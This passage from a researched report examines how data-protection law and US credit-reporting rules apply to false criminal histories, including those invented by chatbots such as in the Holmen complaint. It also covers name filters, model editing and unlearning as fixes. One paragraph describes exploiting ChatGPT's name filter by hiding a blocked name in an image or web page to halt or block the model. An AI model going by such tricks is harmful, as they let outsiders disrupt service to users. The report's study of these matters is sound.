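Suppose that the landlord and both men named Daniel Reyes live in Dublin, and that the rest of their story is the same.

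| Provision | What it requires | What it could mean for the first Daniel Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date; take every reasonable step to erase or correct mistakes without delay | The company must stop attributing his namesake's burglary conviction to him |
| Article 10, criminal data | Process data on offenses and convictions only under official control or with specific legal authorization | The company may need legal authority even to report his theft case correctly |
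| Article 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data on request | The company must add the dismissal to the arrest |
| Article 17, erasure | Delete data on request in certain cases, for example if the company processed it unlawfully | The company may have to remove the theft case altogether |

Like the FCRA's reasonable procedures standard, the GDPR's accuracy duty doesn't make every mistake illegal. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on what the company uses the data for. But the GDPR puts more of the burden on the company, which must be able to show that it complies. Someone who suffers damage, including distress, can claim compensation unless the company proves that it was in no way responsible. In Georgia, Mark Walters had to prove that the company was at fault, which is partly why he lost.

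Article 10 departs further from American practice by allowing only public authorities to keep a comprehensive register of convictions. A private database like First Advantage's would therefore be very hard to justify. In *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024), a television producer phoned a Finnish court to ask whether a contestant had a criminal record, a question close to the landlord's. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a court may not give out such information without requiring the person asking to show a specific interest in it.

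Read literally, Article 10 would also stop an AI developer from collecting old crime reports without legal authorization. Newspapers can rely on exemptions for journalism, but a developer that copies their archives may not be able to. The CJEU has not decided how Article 10 applies to language models, but it faced a similar problem with search engines in 2019.

### Outdated reports of a criminal case

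Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names, though the pages themselves stay online. *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) arose after Google refused four such requests and France's data protection authority, the CNIL, declined to intervene.

One of the four people in the case, a politician known as BH, objected to articles about an investigation into the funding of political parties. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) notes that the articles did not reveal how the investigation ended. Another man's search results included reports of his sentence for sexually assaulting minors.

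The CJEU ruled that the limits on criminal data apply to search engines too. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, points out that these limits cover reports of an investigation or trial whether or not the offense was proven. The first Daniel Reyes's dismissed theft charge would therefore count as criminal data. But a search engine is responsible for linking to a page, not for what someone else wrote on it, so the court ruled that the limits apply only once the person concerned makes a request.

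According to the CJEU's press release *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019), a search engine must remove a link to a report of an earlier stage of a case if the rights of the person named outweigh the interest of people searching for that name. This depends on factors such as the seriousness of the offense, the outcome, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life. If the link stays, the search engine must arrange its results so that the overall picture reflects the current legal position, with pages about that position at the top.

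Reyes would have a strong case for removal, since he is not a public figure and a court dismissed the charge ten years ago. A minister acquitted of fraud might have to accept that reports of the charge stay in the search results, but could insist that reports of the acquittal come first. This is a stronger duty of completeness than Lorraine Martin could enforce against the newspapers in Connecticut. But there may be no report of the dismissal of Reyes's charge for a search engine to put first, so removing the link may be the only remedy that helps him.

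The rule about the overall picture would be easy to adapt to a chatbot by requiring an answer that mentions an arrest to begin with how the case ended. The part of the ruling that lets a search engine wait for a request fits chatbots less well. The CJEU's reason was that a search engine only points to other people's pages. A chatbot writes its own sentences about Reyes, so a court could decide that Article 10 limits what it may report before anyone complains. Developers can reply that nobody could find every crime report in training text that covers much of the web. That is a fair point about training but a weaker one about answers, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about private people's criminal records.

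### Who has to prove the mistake?

In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies asked Google to remove links to articles criticizing the group's investment model. They said the articles contained false claims. Google refused, saying it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

Under the CJEU's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a person who asks a search engine to remove a link must show that the linked information, or a part of it "which is not of minor importance", is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and they do not have to win a lawsuit against the website first. If the evidence is good enough, the search engine must remove the link.

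Google does not have to investigate for itself. If the mistake is not obvious from the evidence, it can refuse the request, and the person can take the matter to a regulator or a court. Once Google learns that such a case is under way, it must warn users that someone is disputing the content.

This is less generous than the FCRA, which requires a screening company to check a disputed entry itself. How much the difference matters depends on the mistake. Someone accused of a murder that never happened can show that the supposed victim is alive. The first Daniel Reyes could send the court's dismissal order, if he kept a copy. To disprove the burglary conviction, he would need something that distinguishes him from a man with the same name and birth year, such as an official certificate showing that he has no convictions.

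A court might put more of the burden on a chatbot provider than on Google. A search engine has no special knowledge of whether a critical article it links to is true, and removing the link could hide accurate journalism. Removing an accusation that a chatbot invented would not hide any journalist's work, and the GDPR already requires the provider to be able to show that its own data processing complies with the accuracy duty.

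The managers also complained about thumbnail photographs, which Google displayed without the articles they came from. The CJEU required Google to weigh the photographs separately, without counting the value they had in those articles. An AI summary also omits the context of its source pages, so a court could apply the same reasoning to a sentence about Reyes's arrest.

### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

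The best-known European complaint about a false criminal history concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role. When he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", ChatGPT's answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. The answer also claimed that he had tried to kill a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

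None of this happened, but some details were close to the truth. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. According to the complaint, he does have three sons, Trondheim is his hometown, and the age gap ChatGPT gave was strikingly similar to the real one (noyb, 2025). These details made the story easier for a neighbor to believe and made it harder to argue that the answer was about someone else.

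Holmen had contacted OpenAI and received a standard reply. The complaint alleges that the company broke the accuracy duty in Article 5(1)(d). It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asks the regulator to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation and to consider a fine. Fines for breaking the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

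According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI responded that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. noyb accepts that ChatGPT's newer web search makes the story less likely to reappear. That lowers the risk to Holmen but does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law when ChatGPT gave the answer.

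Much of the complaint is about which regulator should handle it. Under the GDPR, a company deals mostly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office did not count as that base because it opened only in September 2023, employed mainly sales staff and had no real control over the model. It also accused the Irish regulator of protecting companies by failing to act. The argument does not seem to have kept the case in Norway. Jansen and Meyerdierks wrote in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* in October 2026 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling it. The Commission does not appear to have published a decision by early December, more than twenty months after noyb filed the complaint.

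### Does a warning make a false answer acceptable?

OpenAI tells users that machine learning is "probabilistic" and that its output may not accurately reflect real people. noyb reads this as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the accuracy duty. OpenAI could use the same statement in its defense, arguing that ChatGPT's output is likely text and is not presented as fact. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't inaccurate just because the day stays dry. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose for which a company uses the data.

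The comparison to a forecast works only if the answer itself conveys uncertainty. A forecast gives a probability for an event, but ChatGPT gave Holmen an unqualified statement that a court had convicted him. A general notice elsewhere on the page does not turn that statement into an estimate. Nor does it correct the error, and Article 5(1)(d) requires reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data.

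The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data protection authorities. In a May 2024 report on ChatGPT, an EDPB task force found that telling users about unreliable output helps with transparency but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy duty, because users are likely to take statements about people as fact. The report gave the authorities' preliminary views and did not decide any case. A Munich court was also not persuaded by an AI label in its 2026 ruling against Google, though that case was not about data protection.

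Jansen and Meyerdierks raise the prior question of whether every invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. They think it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional, which seems sensible. If a user asks for a comic story in which Reyes robs a bank on the moon, the result is not an inaccurate record of his past. But an answer to "Does Daniel Reyes have a criminal record?" reads as a factual claim, and it would be odd if a company could escape the accuracy duty because its statement was completely false rather than slightly wrong.

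The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main provisions after leaving the EU, and its regulator also ties accuracy to purpose. In a 2024 response to a consultation on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office said that a tool for creative writing can be less accurate than one that people rely on for facts or for decisions about others. It expected developers to explain how reliable their tools are and what people should use them for. UK courts still apply *GC*, but they don't have to follow *TU and RE*, which came after Brexit. *Erasure requests* (2022), a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, nevertheless treated the ruling in *TU and RE* on who must prove what as an important development. The High Court had already ruled on old convictions in *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018). It ordered Google to remove links about one businessman's conviction but refused another's request, partly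 because the second man showed no remorse and was still in business.

### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

European regulators agree that a chatbot's answer can contain personal data, but they have disagreed about whether the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, contain it too. If the weights do, someone could ask a developer to correct or erase data in the model itself, and the GDPR would also apply to keeping or sharing a copy of the model.

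Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the narrower view in July 2024. The first thesis of HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), reproduced in poklaszlo's *Do large language models store personal data?* (2024), is that merely storing a language model is not processing personal data, because the model contains none. Training breaks text into fragments and records how they relate to one another, so the model has no entry for Daniel Reyes that someone could look up. The commissioner explained that the trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

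Under Hamburg's position, people would still have rights over what a chatbot writes. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, they could ask the provider or operator for information about inputs and outputs, or ask to have them corrected or deleted. Holmen could therefore have complained about the murder story under Hamburg's reading too.

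The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued in December after Ireland's regulator asked for a common position, rejects the idea that AI models are always free of personal data. A developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Regulators must decide case by case, considering every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

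A large chatbot model would have difficulty passing this test. Many models can state a well-known politician's birthday and describe their court cases without searching the web. Hamburg's data protection authority can argue that the model generates those facts each time and does not store them, but the result is much the same for the politician. The EDPB's focus on what people can extract from the model is therefore more useful than a search for a recognizable entry inside it.

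Hamburg's data protection regulator may since have changed its position. Pesch (2025), in a submission to a German consultation, cites two independent sources who said that the regulator expressly gave up its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. Germany's federal data protection commissioner stated in July 2025 that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025).

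Neither side's theory in the dispute over model weights fits invented crimes very well. The EDPB's test asks whether people can extract training data from a model, but ChatGPT had no report of a murder by Holmen to reproduce. A model could pass the test and still invent a conviction for a real person. For such mistakes, the accuracy duty applies most clearly to the model's answer, and the dispute over weights matters mostly for the remedy. A developer can correct an output by blocking one false sentence, but whether it can also correct the model is partly a technical question.

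The EDPB's opinion also applies to businesses that use someone else's model. If the developer trained the model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, regulators should ask whether the business made an appropriate check before using it. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. A tenant screening company in Dublin that has never trained a model would therefore have reason to ask a developer where the training data came from.

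### What regulators have done so far

Italy's data protection authority acted first, temporarily barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT's answers about people were not always accurate. It let the service resume about a month later, after OpenAI made several changes, including adding a way to have inaccurate information erased. OpenAI said at the time that correcting the information was technically impossible.

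The Italian case showed that a regulator can get changes made quickly. But no European authority appears to have made a final decision on whether a chatbot's false claim that someone committed a crime breaches Article 5(1)(d). Holmen's complaint could lead to one, and the Irish regulator's reasoning would matter well beyond his case because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

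### The proposed amendment

The EU may change the GDPR before that happens. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament then have to negotiate a final text, so the current rules still apply.

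The most relevant change is a new Article 88bis, which, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on that basis, but its use for AI training is legally contested. Under the current rules, as the EDPB describes them, a company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they know that the information is online.

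noyb (2026) calls the proposal "digital expropriation" and argues that the interests of AI companies would nearly always win. The text refers to people's existing right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. It would also be of limited use to someone like Reyes, who has no particular reason to suspect that a developer collected a ten-year-old story about him.

The member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data and want to keep the existing one, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition matters for legal histories because the accuracy duty doesn't apply to information outside it.

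The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data and separately requires that the data be accurate, so a legitimate interest in training a model would not satisfy the accuracy duty. Criminal data also needs the specific authorization in Article 10. If the member states' text became law, the first Daniel Reyes could still object to an answer that attributed his namesake's conviction to him, but he might lose his best argument against the developer's use of the 2016 story for training.

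## How can a wrong answer be corrected?

Federal law gives Americans a free procedure, with deadlines, for correcting a false background report, but nothing similar for a false answer from a general chatbot. An AI company can block a false claim or try to change the model that produced it, but in published tests such changes often fail, are easy to reverse or damage the model's other knowledge.

### Disputing a background report

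Suppose a screening company attributes the burglary conviction to the first Daniel Reyes, and the landlord turns him down. Section 1681m of the U.S. Code requires the landlord to notify him of the rejection and identify the company. The notice must also explain that Reyes has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that he can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in it. Even before a rejection, the FCRA lets him ask a consumer reporting agency what is in his file.

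Before rejecting a job applicant because of a report, an employer must give them a copy of it and a written description of their rights, according to the rule reprinted by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides.

Once Reyes disputes the conviction, the screening company must carry out a reinvestigation, a free check of the disputed entry. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out what the company has to do:

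- Within five business days, it must tell whoever supplied the information about the dispute.
- Within 30 days, it must finish checking the entry, taking into account everything relevant that Reyes sends. It can take up to 15 more days if he sends new information during that time.
- It must correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the company cannot verify it.
- Within five business days of finishing, it must send him the result and a revised report.

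If the company receives the dispute on March 5, it normally has until April 4, or April 19 with the extension. It can end the check early if it reasonably considers the dispute frivolous, for example because Reyes has not sent enough information to investigate.

The FCRA also bars the company from restoring a deleted entry unless the supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. If the company restores the entry, it must tell Reyes in writing within five business days.

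If the check does not settle the matter, Reyes can add a short statement, and later reports that include the conviction must note that he disputes it. If the conviction is deleted, he can have the company notify employers who received the old report in the past two years and landlords who received it in the past six months, but he has to name them.

### How well do disputes work?

A successful dispute can correct a report without saving the job or apartment, as happened to Richard Williams at Winn-Dixie. A landlord does not have to wait for the reinvestigation to finish before renting to someone else.

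Employers can also undermine the early warning. Littler, an employment law firm, describes a man with no criminal history who received a "Pre-Adverse Action Notice" after a false report. The notice was supposed to give him a chance to respond before the employer decided, but it stated that the employer had already "decided to revoke" his job offer. Root and Rebound's *What rules must an employer follow if they decide not to hire*, a legal guide for people with records, adds that an employer may say other applicants were better qualified, which makes it hard to prove that the report was the reason.

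The best evidence on how disputes end concerns credit reports. In a large FTC study from 2012, about four in five people who disputed something got at least one change to their report. The agency later followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and nearly 70% still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but the result suggests that people often remain unconvinced after a completed reinvestigation. No comparable study appears to cover criminal background reports.

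A correction at one company may not reach the others. The FCRA requires the nationwide credit bureaus to run an automated system that lets a lender report a mistake to all of them. The law does not require a screening company that deletes the burglary conviction to tell competitors that bought the same court data. Reyes might have to find those companies and dispute the entry with each one.

A company that only resells reports compiled by others has five business days to decide whether it caused the error. If it did, it must fix the error within 20 days of receiving the dispute. Otherwise, it must pass the dispute to the agency that supplied the information.

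### Disputes that turn on the law

Courts have struggled with disputes that require answering a legal question. In one common example, a borrower agrees that a debt exists but argues that the contract was invalid. Many courts used to treat "legal" disputes as outside the FCRA, though the statute makes no such distinction, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Eyes Broad Expansion of Federal Credit Reporting Standards*. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told Bloomberg Law that the distinction had become a "monster" that could swallow consumer protections. In 2023, the CFPB considered changing the rules for legal disputes, as JD Supra's *CFPB Initiates FCRA Rulemaking* reports, but it does not appear to have done so.

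Several appeals courts now ask whether the alleged mistake is "objectively and readily verifiable". The Fourth Circuit adopted this test in March 2025, in a case about a landlord's bill for apartment damage, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Issues Ruling on Furnishers Duty to Investigate Legal Disputes* (2025). Under the test, a company may have to investigate a legal dispute if the answer is straightforward.

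The Tenth Circuit adopted the test on July 20, 2026, and applied it strictly, in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc.* (Tymkovich, 2026). Robbin Ward's daughter rented a Texas apartment in his name, using copies of his driver's license and Social Security card. She fell behind on the rent, and a debt collector reported the debt as his. Ward disputed it as identity theft. The collector investigated for several months and decided its information was correct. A jury awarded Ward $500,000 for distress.

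The appeals court reversed the verdict. It held that Ward had to prove both that the information was wrong and that the collector could readily have verified the error. The collector could not tell from the documents whether Ward was an unknowing victim or had allowed or helped to conceal the fraud. Ward pointed out that the FCRA also requires companies to act on information they cannot verify. The court answered that this rule did not apply, because the collector had concluded that the debt was accurate. On this reading, the rule does little for someone whose dispute a company wrongly rejects.

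*Ward* concerned a business that supplies information to consumer reporting agencies. *Reasonable Reinvestigation, Not Legal Adjudication* (Sarvadi, 2026), a review by lawyers who represent the industry, explains that courts have applied the same test to the agencies. It argues that these companies cannot force witnesses to testify or settle open questions of law. That is a good reason not to make them judge a disputed contract, but a weaker excuse for errors in criminal records, because a court has usually decided the case already and anyone can check its docket.

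Trial courts still differ on which claims of inaccuracy can proceed. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois let a case over a credit card balance proceed after the plaintiff argued that "simple arithmetic" would have revealed the mistake, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026). LexBlog reports that a federal court in Virginia dismissed the claims of a man who had borrowed money for a car that never arrived. The court viewed the dispute over whether he still owed the money as a legal question.

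Most mistakes about Daniel Reyes should be easy to verify. A company can compare his birth date and physical description with the burglary file, or read on the theft docket that the court dismissed the charge. Sealing is sometimes harder to verify, since the company may have to work out whether an automatic sealing law covers a particular charge. The worst case for Reyes would be a thief who gave police Reyes's name and a copy of his license. The court record would then match Reyes closely, and a company might argue under *Ward* that it could not readily verify his denial.

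### Fixing the source of a chatbot's answer

A screening company stores a burglary conviction as an entry that an employee can delete, but a chatbot's false answer may come from a web page, a search index, the model's weights, a saved copy of an earlier answer, or more than one of these.

The newspaper could update its 2016 story to say that the court dismissed the theft charge, or take the story down, but under *Martin* it probably doesn't have to do either. If it updates the story, chatbots that search the web can give better answers once the search index has the new version. But other sites may have copied the original, and a model that learned from the old version will not change until its developer trains it again.

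A search engine can also leave the story out of results for Reyes's name, as European law sometimes requires. This removes one way to find the arrest, but a chatbot that finds nothing useful may answer from what its model learned in training. The reader would then get the same claim without a link or a date.

Correcting the source does not help if the source is already accurate or doesn't exist. The two news stories about men named Daniel Reyes may both be accurate, and the chatbot may introduce the mistake only when it combines them. The murders that ChatGPT attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen never happened, so there was no page about them to correct.

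Saved answers are the easiest to delete, whether a company stores them for reuse or a chatbot keeps them in notes from earlier conversations. But the model can generate the same claim again, and deleting the company's copy doesn't remove a screenshot from a landlord's phone.

### The names ChatGPT would not produce

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever it had to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced this to a filter outside the model that stopped answers containing listed names from reaching the user. The filter also blocked Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

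ChatGPT falsely accused Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem, and within that time, in April 2023, the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggests that this may have been the first time OpenAI blocked a name. Turley, a law professor, had publicly complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, and he said OpenAI never contacted him about it. OpenAI did not explain why it had blocked the other names, though similar complaints are a likely reason.

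OpenAI first responded that ChatGPT might withhold some information to protect people's privacy, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI later removed the block on "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that several other names still caused errors after that.

The filter could not tell apart people with the same name. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer ChatGPT Breaks When Asked About Two Law Professors* notes that nobody could tell which David Mayer the block was about. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because it included a student called David Mayer. People could also exploit the filter. One researcher hid the name in faint type in a picture of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner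 could have added a blocked name to the site's pages to keep ChatGPT from reading them.

Blocking "Daniel Reyes" would stop ChatGPT from attributing a burglary conviction to the wrong man. It would also affect everyone else with that name and prevent the chatbot from reporting the second man's real conviction. The landlord would get an error message, which he might find suspicious, and could then ask a different chatbot.

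The block also did not cover OpenAI's API, which other businesses use to build the company's models into their own products. A tenant screening product that used the API could still have repeated the false claim about Hood.

Microsoft's automatic reply about Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, was a narrower fix. It corrects the record for people who have already seen the accusations, but it also reveals the accusations to people who have not. A filter could instead block only claims that link a name to a crime. For Reyes, this filter would leave the class list working but still suppress true answers about his namesake.

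### Editing a model

Model editing changes what a model says about a particular fact without retraining it from scratch. Some methods alter the weights that seem to hold the fact, while others add a small set of new weights. Researchers have often reported success rates of about 96%.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found much lower rates under realistic conditions. They took questions that the models had answered wrongly, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and edited in the right answer. They then asked the questions as a user would. Edited versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average across six editing methods.

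Much of the gap came from two features of the older tests. They supplied the correct words of the answer as the model went along. If an edited model began with the wrong first name, the test replaced it with "Horacio" before the model generated the surname, "Coppola". The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. This hid a common fault in two of the newer methods, where the edited model gave the right answer and then added something false. "The court dismissed the charge" would not help Reyes if the next sentence said he had served two years for it.

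A company that handles complaints would have to make many edits to the same model. In the same study, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits in a row. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. Yet the standard measure of whether the edits had worked stayed at 100%, so a company that checked only its corrections would not have noticed the damage to the model's other abilities.

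One of the five combinations still scored 60.5% after the 1,000 edits, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the method. The tests also used small models, and the largest AI companies may have better techniques. But none appears to have published evidence that it can reliably correct facts about private people this way.

Even a perfect editing method would have to target facts about the right person. An edit stating that "Daniel Reyes has no burglary conviction" would correct the model's answers about the first man but introduce an error about the second. The edit would have to enable the model to distinguish the two men, which would help only if the landlord supplied more than a name.

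### Training a model to forget

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training documents. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the term too loosely and set out a strict definition. Let D be all the training data and F the documents to forget. The ideal comparison is a model trained from the beginning on everything in D except F. Training involves some randomness, so the definition compares the range of models that each process could produce:

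Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

Dist measures how different the two ranges are, and τ is the largest difference the tester will accept. With exact unlearning, there is no difference.

The definition works for the theft arrest, where F would contain the 2016 story and every copy of it. It does not help Holmen, because there was no murder report to forget. For the burglary conviction, F would have to contain accurate reports about the second Daniel Reyes.

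Retraining a large model for each request would be extremely expensive, so most methods adjust the existing one. A basic method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. Other methods teach the model to refuse certain questions or to give a replacement answer. Yoon and colleagues say these approaches mostly suppress information. Tests often count a model as having forgotten something just because it no longer gives the expected answer, so a model could pass by refusing every question.

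Even if Reyes only wants a model never to mention his arrest, it matters whether the information has been erased or just suppressed, because suppressed information can return. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used six unlearning methods to make the model Yi-6B forget a set of research abstracts and computer code. One method lowered its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of further training on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%.

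Showing the model the forgotten text again is a severe test, but something similar could happen by accident. If the 2016 story stays online, it may be in the developer's next round of training data. Xu and colleagues found that even unrelated training data could bring back suppressed knowledge, though more slowly. They also found that a long series of unlearning requests could make a model much worse at everything, sometimes permanently.

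### Forgotten facts that return after compression

Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. This compression can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that compression to 4 bits per weight recovered up to 83% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

Compressing a model can largely undo unlearning, because compression rounds the model's weights. According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, unlearning typically changes each weight in a model with 8 billion weights by about 0.000001, while the values that a common 4-bit format can store are about 0.00084 apart. Nearly every weight therefore rounds to the same value as before unlearning, and the compressed model behaves much like the original.

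Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested this on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They trained it to forget 400 questions and answers about 40 fictional authors while remembering 3,600 about others. The table shows their own method and the four existing methods that had clearly worked before compression.

| Method | Accuracy on facts to forget | The same after 4-bit compression | Accuracy on facts to keep |
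|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GradDiff looked best before compression, but compression raised the model's accuracy on the facts it was supposed to forget nineteenfold. The study's own method kept those facts suppressed but also erased nearly everything the model was supposed to remember. A weaker version preserved more of that knowledge, but the model no longer forgot properly.

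These results come only from simulated compression of a small set of added weights. When the researchers merged those weights into the main model before 4-bit compression, the forgotten facts did not return. Their 8-bit results also raise doubts about the simulation. With one method, the model had barely forgotten anything and still answered 64% of the questions correctly, yet it scored zero after 8-bit compression, which suggests that the compressed model had stopped working properly.

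Newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested whether a model could still repeat forgotten news articles word for word, using a score of overlap with the original text. After 4-bit compression, the score rose from about 1 to 6, which is still low. But a similar score for answering questions about the articles rose from about 19 to 29. For Reyes, the answers matter more, because a chatbot can tell a landlord about his arrest without quoting the 2016 story. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports much more durable forgetting without a large loss of other abilities.

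Unlearning can also damage information that nobody asked to remove. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the facts closest to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representation were damaged most. In Reyes's case, those could include the dismissal of the theft charge. A model that lost the dismissal but kept some trace of the arrest would be worse than the original. According to *PreUnlearn* (2026), standard tests of general knowledge can miss this kind of damage.

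For now, a filter is a more dependable way to stop a known false claim than editing or unlearning, despite its side effects. A company can add one quickly, check that it works and remove it if it causes problems. Editing and unlearning could eventually be more precise, but the published results do not yet justify relying on either for a stream of individual complaints.

### How to complain to an AI company

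Under OpenAI's 2025 privacy policy, people could report false statements about themselves in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every mistake for technical reasons, in which case people could ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output. In its own 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a reasonable effort to correct false personal information in its models' answers, with a similar warning. Google and Microsoft take complaints about their search products through online forms. Google also lets people request an update when a page in its search results has changed.

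The results have varied. Hood got a filter within his 28-day deadline, while Holmen got a standard reply. Google's AI kept making false claims about the Munich publishers after they complained, and Robby Starbuck and James Keene say the same happened to them. These cases became public because people were dissatisfied, so the cases may make the channels look worse than they are. None of the four companies appears to publish how many such requests about AI answers it receives, or how many succeed.

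In Europe, a company normally has one month to respond to a correction request under the GDPR, and can take two more if the request is complex. No US federal law sets a correction deadline for general chatbots. California residents can ask many companies to correct their personal information and should get a response within 45 days, but the state's law excludes much of what is in public records.

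Reyes cannot use any of these channels unless he learns of the false answer, and asking the chatbot himself may produce a different answer. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2025) describes WikiMem, a tool that measures what a model has learned about a particular person. It could become something like a file disclosure, but its developers have tested it only on publicly available models and on people listed in Wikidata, a database that would leave out most rental applicants.

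One FCRA notice may apply even if a chatbot provider is not a consumer reporting agency. Section 1681m covers lenders that refuse someone a personal loan because of information about their character or reputation from an outside source other than such an agency. The lender must tell the person that they can make a written request for the reasons, and must disclose the nature of the information if they do. If a bank rejected Reyes because of a chatbot's answer, he could learn that it had relied on a supposed burglary conviction. The rule doesn't cover landlords or employers.

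### FCRA steps and their AI equivalents

| FCRA step | What the person gets | Closest equivalent for a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| File disclosure | A copy of what the company holds | Asking the chatbot about oneself, though its answers vary |
| Notice before an employer's decision | The report and a description of rights | None |
| Notice after a rejection | The company's name and a right to a free copy | None for jobs or housing; for personal loans, a right to ask for the reasons |
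| Reinvestigation | A free check, normally within 30 days | A correction request, with a legal deadline in Europe but not under US federal law |
| Correction or deletion | A fix if the entry is wrong or the company cannot verify it | A filter, a change to the source, model editing or unlearning |
| Limits on restoring deleted entries | Certification by the supplier and written notice | None; a new model or web page can bring the claim back |
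| Statement of dispute | A note in later reports | An automatic reply like the one Microsoft added for Bernklau |
| Notice to past recipients | A correction sent to people who saw the old report | None |
| Dispute through a reseller | A fix, or referral to the agency that supplied the information | None; a filter on the developer's own chatbot may not cover other products that use its model |

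## Which duties should apply to AI systems?

Reformers disagree about what should trigger a duty: a complaint, a careless design, any answer, or the use of an answer to make a decision. The strongest case is for accuracy duties whenever a chatbot links a private person to a crime, with stricter limits on old and sealed records when the user is screening job applicants or tenants.

### Blocking a claim after a complaint

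In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh proposed that AI companies run a system he calls notice-and-blocking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains how it would work. Someone tells the company that its chatbot has invented, for example, a federal prosecution. An employee checks whether any record of the case exists. If none does, the company adds the claim to a list, and a filter checks new answers against the list before users see them, without changing the model.

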